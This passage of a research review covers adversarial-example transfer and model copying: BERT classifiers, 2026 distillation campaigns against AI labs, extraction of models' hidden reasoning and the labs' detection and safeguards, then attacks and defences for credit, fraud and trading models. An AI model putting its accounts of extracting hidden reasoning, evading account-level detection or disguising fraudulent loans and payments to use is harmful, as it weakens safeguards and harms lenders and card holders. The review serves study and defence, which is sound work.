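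They tested a defence in this setup. For each query, the service produces 100 alternative translations. Among those close to its original answer, it returns the one that would move a student's weights in the direction most different from the original's. At the strictest setting, transfer fell from 38% to 27%. The defence also lowers the quality of the service's own translations. In one configuration, the target's BLEU score dropped from 34.6 to 33.8 and the student's from 34.5 to 32.7. The defence doesn't reduce the 11.5% transfer from an independent surrogate, which never trains on the service's output.

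### Copied text classifiers

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) returned to classifiers in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, which developers can download and train further for tasks such as telling good reviews from bad ones. They built four targets this way, all of which returned probabilities, and copied each with a student that also started from BERT. They queried each target with Amazon reviews or with news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, using as many queries as the target had training texts. At Google's prices of the time, labelling them would have cost between $7.10 and $520.

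The attack looks for the words with the largest gradients in the student and misspells them, for example by typing "0h" for "oh".

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Transfer rate, student trained on probabilities | Transfer rate, student trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
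| News topics | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

He and coauthors conclude that the student greatly improves transfer, but they compared their attack only with three others that don't use gradients. The success of those attacks also varied with the number of queries used to train the student, so they evidently ran on the student too. The comparison therefore shows that the student's gradients are useful, but not whether a BERT model trained on public reviews without the target's answers would have done worse.

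The last column is better evidence that the answers matter. With the same target, student architecture and queries, transfer fell by 8 to 15 points when the target returned only labels, although the students' accuracy fell by at most 2.6. But training on probabilities might produce a better surrogate for any target, as may have happened with Pradhan's distilled students.

Attacks also transferred better when the student's architecture was closer in size to the target's. Against a target built on the large version of BERT, the transfer rate was 59.3% for a large student and 42.7% for a small one. Against a small target, it was 37.2% for the large student and 47.5% for the small one.

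Adding noise to the probabilities worked badly as a defence. On Trustpilot reviews, enough noise to cut the transfer rate to 28.3% also cut the target's accuracy to 63.2%. A student trained on the noisy answers reached 82.7%, making it more accurate than the defended target.

A copy can help an attacker extract private information as well as cause wrong answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, used copied BERT models to infer private details in the target's training data, such as the age and gender of the people who wrote the texts.

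### The campaigns of 2026

Recent work on copying language models is mostly about copying their skills. The most valuable output for this purpose is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting that reasoning to protect a model from unwanted students. The companies call this kind of copying adversarial distillation, which OpenAI defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The term is unrelated to adversarial examples and to the methods for training robust students that are also called adversarial distillation.

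In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said they wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can guide another model's training. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but its announcement doesn't include that data.

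In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development.

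Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The claim could only be true of later updates to DeepSeek's models, after the stated period.

OpenAI made a narrower accusation about July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the company counted 16,000 requests over two days, from over 4,000 users, that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one group, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Independent researchers also found ways to expose the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic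 and Google, but these attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add, in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and accused Washington of a double standard. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Moonshot had denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation.

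The charge of a double standard has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company, xAI. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the dispute is largely about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that Chinese companies openly describe training smaller, cheaper models on American models' answers. It also notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

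### From copying skills to attacking the source

In all these accounts the aim is a better or cheaper model. An attacker who only wanted gradients would have little use for 13 million exchanges about coding. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the copied material speeds up development by preparing a model for its next stage of training, which rewards correct solutions. A model that has learned from a stronger one's answers can solve more of the problems in that stage, so it learns more from them.

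There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used a distilled language model to attack its teacher, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies don't report a case. Besides harm to their own businesses, they worry that someone might use the copy to harm third parties. The nearest precedent is still the 2020 translation study, which disclosed the weaknesses to the three companies.

An attacker could conceivably use a distilled student to develop attacks on the original model, because attacks on safeguards can transfer between language models. But an attacker can download a capable model for free and use it as an independent surrogate. Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that a distilled student would work better.

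### Why safeguards may stay behind

The laboratories stress the danger of a student that copies the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, warns that such a copy raises the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, gives the example of a student that helps with cyberattacks its teacher would have refused to assist.

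One reason is that many safeguards are separate from the model. A company may run classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it can ban accounts. Training a student on the model's answers copies neither safeguard.

Refusals come from the model itself, but a student learns them only if they appear in its training data. Someone who asks millions of ordinary programming questions will rarely see one, and can leave out any that turn up. Unlike the spelling error planted in Nano-GPT, a refusal to help with weapons appears only when somebody asks about weapons. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass on the refusals either, because it depends on the student and teacher sharing a base model, and a rival company doesn't have the teacher's.

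Skills, by contrast, carry over from one subject to another. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many harmless answers about code and defensive security may learn skills that are equally useful for breaking into systems.

This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't prove that every distilled model is unsafe. Anthropic says that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but gives no measurements. A student would learn to refuse some requests from any refusals left in its training data, and its developer can add other safeguards.

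### What the laboratories do about it

OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' hidden reasoning. It trains the models to refuse requests for that reasoning, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, and restricts how customers can reuse stored reasoning. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Their success rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

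These are OpenAI's own figures, and both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests. Even a rate of 0.2% can matter at this scale, because a million undetected attempts would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning.

It is also unclear how much a student loses without the teacher's reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's included only what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario, 2026), a Spanish news report, reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, but that after a second round it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power tested. With less computing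 power, the other copy did better. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills.

Detection is difficult because the queries come from so many accounts. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Papernot's group had expected colluding users to split up their queries in this way. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as many versions of one prompt aimed at the same narrow skill, and shares what it finds with other laboratories.

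The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Wallace's group had tried something similar for translation, but altered every customer's answers. Altering only the answers sent to suspicious accounts leaves most customers unaffected, though anyone wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing why.

None of this stops a company from buying logs of other people's conversations with a model, conducted through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes such purchases as much harder to prevent. The buyer sends no queries, so the model's owner has no suspicious traffic to detect.

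## Credit scoring and fraud detection models

A lender's model takes a loan application as one row of a table, with fields such as income, loan amount and number of open accounts. A fraud detector takes a card payment in the same form. Both models usually have two possible outputs, which are repay or default for a loan and genuine or fraudulent for a payment. The attacker wants the model to accept a row that it would otherwise reject.

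Researchers have transferred attacks between such models, but the experiments described here trained surrogates on correct labels, and usually on the same records as the target, rather than on the target's answers. The attacker would therefore need a bank's own history of loans or frauds, a far stronger assumption than in the 2016 attack, where the student needed only the target's answers.

### How a table row differs from an image

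A loan applicant can't edit a credit bureau's records the way an attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph. Researchers call the fields an attacker can change mutable features. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) divide the fields of a card payment into three groups. The fraudster chooses some, such as the amount, and knows but can't change others, such as the card's brand. The rest are hidden from the fraudster because the bank calculates them from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal.

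Having few mutable features changes the arithmetic of transfer. If $A$ is the set of mutable features, the target's margin after the attack becomes

$$M_T(x') \approx M_T(x) - \varepsilon \sum_{j \in A} g_{T,j}\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{S,j})$$

where $g_{T,j}$ and $g_{S,j}$ are the two models' gradients for field $j$. In an image, $A$ contains every pixel, and a surrogate with only 60% of the signs right still does damage because hundreds of small effects add up. With four mutable fields of equal weight, a single wrong sign halves the effect. If the target gives those fields little weight, even a perfect surrogate achieves little.

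Fields also depend on one another. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of body mass index, which has to change whenever height or weight does. Loan data has a stricter case, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, build into their tests. The monthly instalment follows from the loan amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

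$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\, r (1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

An attack that treats the fields of an application like pixels can produce invalid inputs. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowered the instalment to $320 and left the other fields alone, a simple check would reject the application before it reached the model. Categories can also become invalid. A model usually stores a card's brand as a row of zeros with a single 1, so an attack that changes each number slightly might describe a card as mostly Visa and partly Mastercard, which no real card can be.

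The size of a change to an input matters less for credit and payment data than for images. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudulent payment needn't look like the original at all, because investigators see only the few payments that the system flags. Itzhakev and colleagues agree that size is a poor measure, but they want the altered row to stay consistent with ordinary data, since automatic checks could otherwise detect it.

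Many banks use gradient-boosted trees, often built with the popular program XGBoost. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Like single decision trees, they have no useful gradient. An attacker must either search by trial and error or compute gradients on a different kind of model, so a surrogate can help even someone with full access to the target.

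When a model has only two classes, any error on a bad loan or a fraudulent payment gives the attacker the answer they want. This makes it easier to force a chosen answer than on ImageNet, where attackers using a single surrogate hardly ever managed it.

Each query also gives less information when the model has only two classes. A digit label carries up to 3.3 bits, while an approval or refusal carries at most one. If a detector flags 0.17% of payments, its answer on a typical payment carries less than 0.02 bits. An attacker would need to choose queries near the decision boundary to train a student, and each query would be a real payment or application.

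That cost is the largest difference from the services of 2016, where 800 queries came to about eight cents. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster can't separate testing from attacking, because the bank judges every payment and may block the card. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) claim success rates above 90% for an attack that queries the target directly, using only labels and no student. They say it needs few queries per row, but even a few means several applications in an applicant's name before one succeeds.

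### From a logistic regression to a random forest

In *Foe for Fraud* (August 2025), Fok, Zeng and colleagues tested transfer on a well-known public dataset of 284,807 card payments made in Europe over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same data. They then used the fast gradient sign method on the regression to disguise frauds it had detected, and tested the altered payments that evaded the regression on the forest.

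The surrogate regression's recall, the share of frauds it caught, fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 disguised frauds it missed, 34 also got past the forest, a transfer rate of 94%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The rate covers only frauds that had already got past the regression. This is fair, because an attacker would submit only those, but it doesn't mean that 94% of all frauds could get past the forest.

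The attack's changes are hard to interpret. To protect customers, the publisher of the data replaced most fields with 28 principal components, each a mixture of the original fields. The attack shifted each component, the time and the amount by 2.2. In the published example, the amount fell only from 19.73 to 17.53, but one component went from −0.06 to 2.14 and another from −0.15 to −2.35. A fraudster can't set these components one by one, and nobody without the original fields can tell whether any real payment would produce the altered row.

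Fok and colleagues also found that the regression's recall stayed at 56% when they raised the budget further, and they suggest that the attack had reached a limit. But logistic regression has no such limit. Its weighted sum keeps falling as the step grows, so a large enough step should disguise every fraud. Recall most likely stopped falling because the computer rounded some tiny gradients to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. If so, the frauds that the regression still caught were not especially hard to disguise.

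### Transfer to and from tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many artificial tables. For a new task, the user gives it labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to classify, and it infers the pattern without further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, as both targets and surrogates.

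One of their three datasets came from the American lender Lending Club and had 28 fields linked by 9 rules. The attack kept to those rules. It used gradient steps first and, where these failed, a slower search that needs no gradients. The budget was 0.5 on the researchers' scale. The table shows the share of bad loans that each target still caught when the attacker used various surrogates. VIME and STG are neural networks designed for tabular data.

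| Surrogate | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Random forest | 27.5% (itself) | 42.1% | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% (itself) | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% | 9.2% (itself) | 22.7% |
| TabICL | 34.8% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 10.1% (itself) |

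Attacks built on VIME did about as much damage to XGBoost and both foundation models as direct attacks, which had full access to the models. They did far more damage to the random forest, which caught only 6.5% of bad loans under the VIME attack, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. The direct attack could only search the forest by trial and error, while VIME supplied gradients. Part of a forest's fairly robust performance under direct attack may therefore come from the attacker's method, as it does for a network with masked gradients.

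STG was a poor surrogate, probably because it was hard to fool. It still caught 52.6% of bad loans when the researchers attacked it directly, so the attack often had no successful example to transfer to the target. An attacker who can't test on the target wouldn't know which surrogate to choose, and a good choice for one task can fail on another. On a dataset of web addresses, using VIME as the surrogate only reduced the share of the positive class that TabPFNv2 caught from 97.0% to 90.0%.

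The foundation models were better surrogates for XGBoost than a random forest was, and they need little data. But VIME beat both on the loan data, so the main reason to choose the foundation models is convenience.

All these surrogates used the same loan dataset as their targets, with the correct labels. Djilani and colleagues also tested an attacker with less of the target's data. In that test, the surrogate and target were the same foundation model with different contexts.

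| Surrogate's context | Bad loans TabPFNv2 still caught | Bad loans TabICL still caught |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| A tenth of the target's context | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 10,000 other loans from the same lender | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| The target's exact context | 9.2% | 10.1% |

A surrogate with the exact context is identical to the target, so the last row amounts to full access. With 10,000 other loans, the attack achieved 54% of the full-access effect on TabPFNv2 and 64% on TabICL. With a tenth of the context, it achieved 27% and 33%. Djilani and colleagues write that other loans worked better than the exact context, but their figures show the opposite. The results also varied a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points for TabPFNv2 with other loans.

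Exact knowledge of the target's records mattered much less on a medical dataset. TabPFNv2's recall on the positive class fell from 70.5% without an attack to 35.4% when the surrogate had other records from the same source, and to 30.8% when it had the exact context. The advantage of having the target's own data therefore depends on the task, and published transfer rates from surrogates trained on that data may overstate the threat from outsiders by a little or a lot.

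### When the test applies the rules

An attack that ignores a table's rules produces mostly impossible rows. One fix is to run the attack as usual, then discard the rows that break a rule. FraudBench, a benchmark from August 2026, compares this filtering with applying the rules during the attack.

Zeng and colleagues ran a ten-step gradient attack with full access to a small neural network, so these results don't involve transfer. They tested four versions on each dataset:

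- The first ignores the rules and counts every success.
- The second runs the same attack and then filters out impossible rows.
- The third repairs the row after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment from the current amount, rate and term.
- The fourth also freezes every field that an attacker couldn't change.

The benchmark randomly samples a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that sample, which gives the approximate row counts in the table. The other columns show how many rows were both valid and given a different answer after the attack, averaged over three runs.

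| Data | Test rows | Of these, bad | Filtered afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired, with frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 26,800 | 5,400 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 11,800 | 410 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 25,900 | 160 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A low success count after filtering may only mean that the attack rarely produced valid rows, not that the model is practically safe. On the loan data, the unconstrained attack changed thousands of decisions, but about 99.9% of them were on impossible rows, so filtering left fewer than 4 successes in 26,800 rows. With the same budget, an attack constrained to follow the rules from the start had 2,832.3 successes, more than one row in ten.

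Freezing fields raised the count on the loans. Going by the published success shares, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without frozen fields, but when no fields were frozen it broke other rules that the repair step didn't fix, so only 73% of the altered decisions were on valid rows. The network evidently relied so much on fields the applicant controls that losing access to the others didn't hinder the attacker. For online payments, freezing fields cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, because the attacker couldn't change most of what the model used.

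Zeng and colleagues count any changed decision, including a good loan that the model now refuses, which no applicant would want. Even if all 2,832.3 changed decisions were bad loans that now passed, they would make up just over half of the bad loans in the test set. The network was weak even before the attack. Its PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks bad loans above good ones, was 0.308, while a random ranking would score about 0.20. Many loans probably lay close to its decision boundary.

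The budget also prevents the repaired attacks from changing categories, which the paper doesn't discuss. No number may change by more than 0.1, so when a category is stored as a one among zeros, the one can fall only to 0.9 and a zero can rise only to 0.1. The repair step then restores the original category. The attacks could therefore change amounts but not a loan's purpose or a card's brand, even though a real applicant can choose the purpose freely.

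The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is partly due to the gradient attack. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help. It didn't enforce the rules either, yet 38.9% of the loans were valid afterwards, compared with 0.1% after the gradient attack. Some of those valid loans may be ones that Square Attack never changed. Even so, filtering for valid loans afterwards is much more misleading for an attack that slightly changes every field than for one that can leave most of a row unchanged.

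Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack to compare the neural network with XGBoost and an average of several models. On online payments, the network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037) when the test counted every altered row. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the network the lowest (0.432). Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can determine which model a bank would pick. But the network's filtered score is almost the same as its score without an attack (0.433), so the evaluation apparently restores the original row whenever the altered one is invalid. If so, the filtered ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy rather than robustness.

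### Whether an outsider could build the surrogate

Lunghi and colleagues argue that attacks through surrogates are "extremely hard to apply" to card fraud, because the attacker needs labelled payments, which banks don't share. The patterns in the data also change over time, so an old surrogate may no longer match a detector that the bank keeps updating. And the attacker can't fill in the hidden fields without knowing the card's history. Earlier researchers assumed the fraudster had obtained that history by infecting the victim's device.

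In the image attacks of 2016, training a student got around the shortage of labels. Here the attacker would run short of cards instead, because getting each label means using a card that the bank may block. The bank's answers are also noisier than MetaMind's. Lunghi and colleagues describe a typical detector as a combination of human-written rules and machine learning, so a student would learn from refusals that may have nothing to do with the model.

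They did not test any of this on surrogates. Their experiments compare their own attack, which learns by trial and error which payments get through, with one that imitates genuine payments. On simulated data, with the card and terminal histories hidden, their attack succeeded in 24% of its first 300 attempts against a random forest and 28% of its first 4,000. The forest already missed about 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack gained little. Against a neural network, which missed about as many ordinary frauds, the rates were 80% and 97%. Demontis and colleagues found a similar gap for malware, where random forests resisted an attacker who could change only a few features.

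Few fraudsters have enough stolen cards to make those 4,000 attempts. In the experiment, a blocked card also has no consequence beyond the lost attempt. The results support the general point that hidden fields can protect some models, but they provide little evidence of how a surrogate would have done under the same conditions.

Lunghi and colleagues' argument that an attacker would lack labelled data is also weaker for loans than for cards. Lending Club's public records cover more than a million loans and include their outcomes. Lunghi and colleagues concede that old data or another institution's data might work if its patterns are similar enough. The tests by Djilani's group partly support this, since a surrogate trained on other loans from the same lender achieved more than half of the full effect. The group did not test loans from a different lender, which is what an attacker would most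 often have.

Public loan data records which borrowers repaid, whereas a student trained on a lender's decisions would learn which applicants that lender accepts. Two lenders could agree closely about who will repay and still refuse different people because their rules or risk tolerance differ. Copying a lender's answers could therefore give an attacker information missing from public data, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

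### Losses when only the applicant's fields change

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues report much smaller losses in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (September 2026). They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and attacked three models with full access to each. The attacker could change only fields that the researchers considered within an applicant's control, and the gradient attacks apparently changed just four numeric ones: income, debt relative to income, and the balance and usage of revolving credit.

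The main metric reported is the ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. The logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862. Taking many small steps did not change this result, as expected for a linear model, because its gradient always points the same way.

The share of defaults that the regression caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, which matters more to a lender than the modest-looking drop in AUC. The published figures imply about 12,300 defaults in each test set, so the regression would have missed roughly 1,330 more of them. Another attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. It left the AUC higher, at 0.870, but cut the share of defaults caught to 56.2%. A loan that DeepFool has pushed just over the boundary is still scored as riskier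 than most good loans, so the attack affects the ranking, which AUC measures, less than it affects the lending decisions.

| Model | Defaults caught, no attack | One sign step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Transformer for tables | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

Niewzwaag and colleagues also damaged rows at random, setting some fields to their highest or lowest values and swapping categories. This lowered the regression's AUC to 0.861, as much as the gradient attack did, but the regression still caught 73.7% of defaults because random damage makes some loans look worse and others better. The comparison isn't exact, since the random changes could alter the applicant's postcode and the gradient attacks evidently could not, but it suggests that AUC alone is a poor way to tell a deliberate attack from bad data.

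The models' starting AUC of 0.904 on this subset of Lending Club's loans is surprisingly high. On another version of the company's records, the foundation models that Djilani's group tested reached only about 0.71 without any attack. The difference suggests that some field in the subset reveals more about the outcome than a lender would normally know. If the gradient attacks couldn't change that field, it would have protected the models, and the losses would be larger on realistic data.

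The attacker's budget, however, seems to have been larger in Niewzwaag and colleagues' study than in FraudBench. They rescaled each field to run from 0 to 1, then allowed changes of 0.1. Incomes ran up to $8.7 million before they removed extreme values. If the highest remaining income were $500,000, the attacker could add $50,000. In FraudBench, 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be about $6,200 for these incomes. Niewzwaag and colleagues' attack also didn't have to keep the fields consistent, so it could raise an applicant's income without adjusting the debt-to-income ratio.

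These attacks had full access to the model. An attack built on a surrogate would normally do less damage at the same perturbation budget. It could change only four fields, so it would have little room for error in choosing whether to raise or lower each one.

### What defences achieved

Adversarial training gave the best results in most of these studies. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training data with loans altered by one attack or a mixture of attacks. The table shows the share of defaults that the logistic regression detected after this training.

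| Training data | No attack | One sign step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| With loans altered by one sign step | 71.0% | 86.8% | 74.5% |
| With loans altered by a mixture of attacks | 74.6% | 83.4% | 75.9% |

After training on sign-step attacks, the regression caught more defaults under that attack than without one, and its AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.947. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain this surprising result by noting that the attack moves fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Since the attack tries to make defaults look like good loans, these fixed changes become a sign of default. Smaller or less regular changes would not reveal an attack in this way, so the DeepFool column is the better guide. Even under DeepFool, training on the mixture restored the defence to about its normal level, while lowering performance on unaltered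 loans by about one percentage point.

FraudBench reports a similar result for its neural network. Under the attack with repaired rows and frozen fields, adversarial training raised the PR-AUC on loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack. The gains on online payments (from 0.412 to 0.453) and simulated card payments (from 0.501 to 0.577) were smaller, but the attack had also done less damage there.

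Zeng and colleagues tried pulling any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit, but it didn't help. The PR-AUC stayed at 0.105 on loans and fell on both kinds of payment. This isn't surprising, since a change of 0.1 standard deviations rarely makes a value extreme. Averaging the outputs of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network did much worse than the single network on payments, with a PR-AUC of 0.030 on online payments. It did best on the 2013 card data, but that test set contains only about ten frauds, too few to rank defences.

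For foundation models, Djilani and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged and replaced part of the context with altered rows that kept their correct labels. TabPFNv2 then caught 41.2% of bad loans under their strongest attack, compared with about 9% before. Retraining the weights instead raised the share to only 12.0%. Precision hardly changed with the new context, so the improvement didn't come from refusing far more borrowers.

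The attack used in training mattered a great deal. When the researchers built the context with gradient steps alone, TabPFNv2 caught 42.0% of bad loans under the same gradient attack but only 14.7% under the stronger one. On web addresses, the figures were 94.7% and 25.9%. This looks like gradient masking again, so examples built on a surrogate might also expose the remaining errors.

Adversarial training made some conventional networks much more robust but left others catching few or no bad loans. Under attack, a TabTransformer, another neural network for tables, caught 5.6% of bad loans before this training and 69.9% after it. STG had been the most robust network before the training, but afterwards it caught only 16.7% even without an attack, and TabNet caught none. A bank that applied the method without checking how the model performs without an attack could end up with one that approves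 almost everyone.

Itzhakev and colleagues propose looking for suspicious rows instead of hardening the model. Their detector compares each row with ordinary rows of the class the model assigned to it. If a disguised fraud passes as genuine, some of its values may be common among all payments but rare among genuine ones, and the comparison would reveal this. They tested the detector on data about social media users, hospital patients and video quality, so its value for loans and payments is unknown.

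With tabular data, unlike images, a lender can also defend its model by giving more weight to fields that applicants can't change, or by verifying the ones they can. In FraudBench's results on online payments, freezing the fields that attackers can't control removed about 95% of the valid successes, which suggests how much this defence could achieve. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking applications against outside sources. Unlike a limit on queries, this defence works just as well against an independent surrogate as against a student, because neither can help an attacker change a field that the bank controls.

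None of these studies tested its defended models against adversarial examples transferred from a surrogate model, even though the signs of gradient masking make that test more important.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Niewzwaag and colleagues summarise the resulting duties as risk management, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Article 15 also lists adversarial examples among the threats that high-risk systems should address where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe a particular attack, budget or way of handling impossible rows.

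The US laws that Niewzwaag and colleagues cite, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, concern discrimination and accountability more than attacks on models. The 2025 NIST report defines common terms for such attacks and discusses ways to reduce the risk, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a test that lenders must pass.

Niewzwaag and colleagues want lenders to test models against several kinds of attack during validation and ongoing monitoring, and to track the share of defaults caught under attack. Zeng and colleagues want reports to give both the loss of accuracy and the number of valid successes. These details matter for any future rule, because a lender required only to "test robustness" could filter out impossible rows afterwards and truthfully report 3.7 successes for a model that has 2,832.3 under a more realistic test.

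## Trading models

A trading firm doesn't show outsiders its model's outputs, whereas an outsider can at least collect a lender's approvals and refusals. The trading model predicts price movements from market data, and other software inside the firm turns the predictions into orders. An outsider can't choose the model's inputs or see its predictions, so they have nothing to train a student on. They can still influence the inputs, because all traders use the same market data, and it includes the attacker's own orders.

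That leaves independent surrogates, which are easier to build here than for card fraud. Past prices and orders are widely available, and they also provide the labels, since they show whether a price rose in the next few seconds. Timing is a harder problem, because a minute of market data is over before the attacker can work out the best change to it. Researchers have therefore used universal perturbations, which the attacker prepares from old data and applies to whatever comes next.

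Two studies first posted in 2020 tested this idea, one with an attacker who places orders and the other with an attacker who tampers with a price feed. The models were simple even by 2020 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on current models.

### Placing orders to mislead a price predictor

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that read the order book, an exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell a stock. They used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each snapshot of the book held the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with the number of shares at each. The researchers reduced it to one number, the size-weighted average:

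$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_j\, n_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{20} n_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is one of the twenty prices, from either side of the book, and $n_j$ is the number of shares at that price. Each model received one minute of these averages, taken every hundredth of a second, or 6,000 numbers. It predicted whether the stock would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers trained three kinds of model: a linear classifier, a neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step.

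An attacker can shift the size-weighted average price in an order book without changing any existing price. Suppose the book contains only an offer to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and an offer to sell 1,000 at $9.01. The average is $9.0050, and an offer to buy another 100 shares at $9.00 lowers it to about $9.0048.

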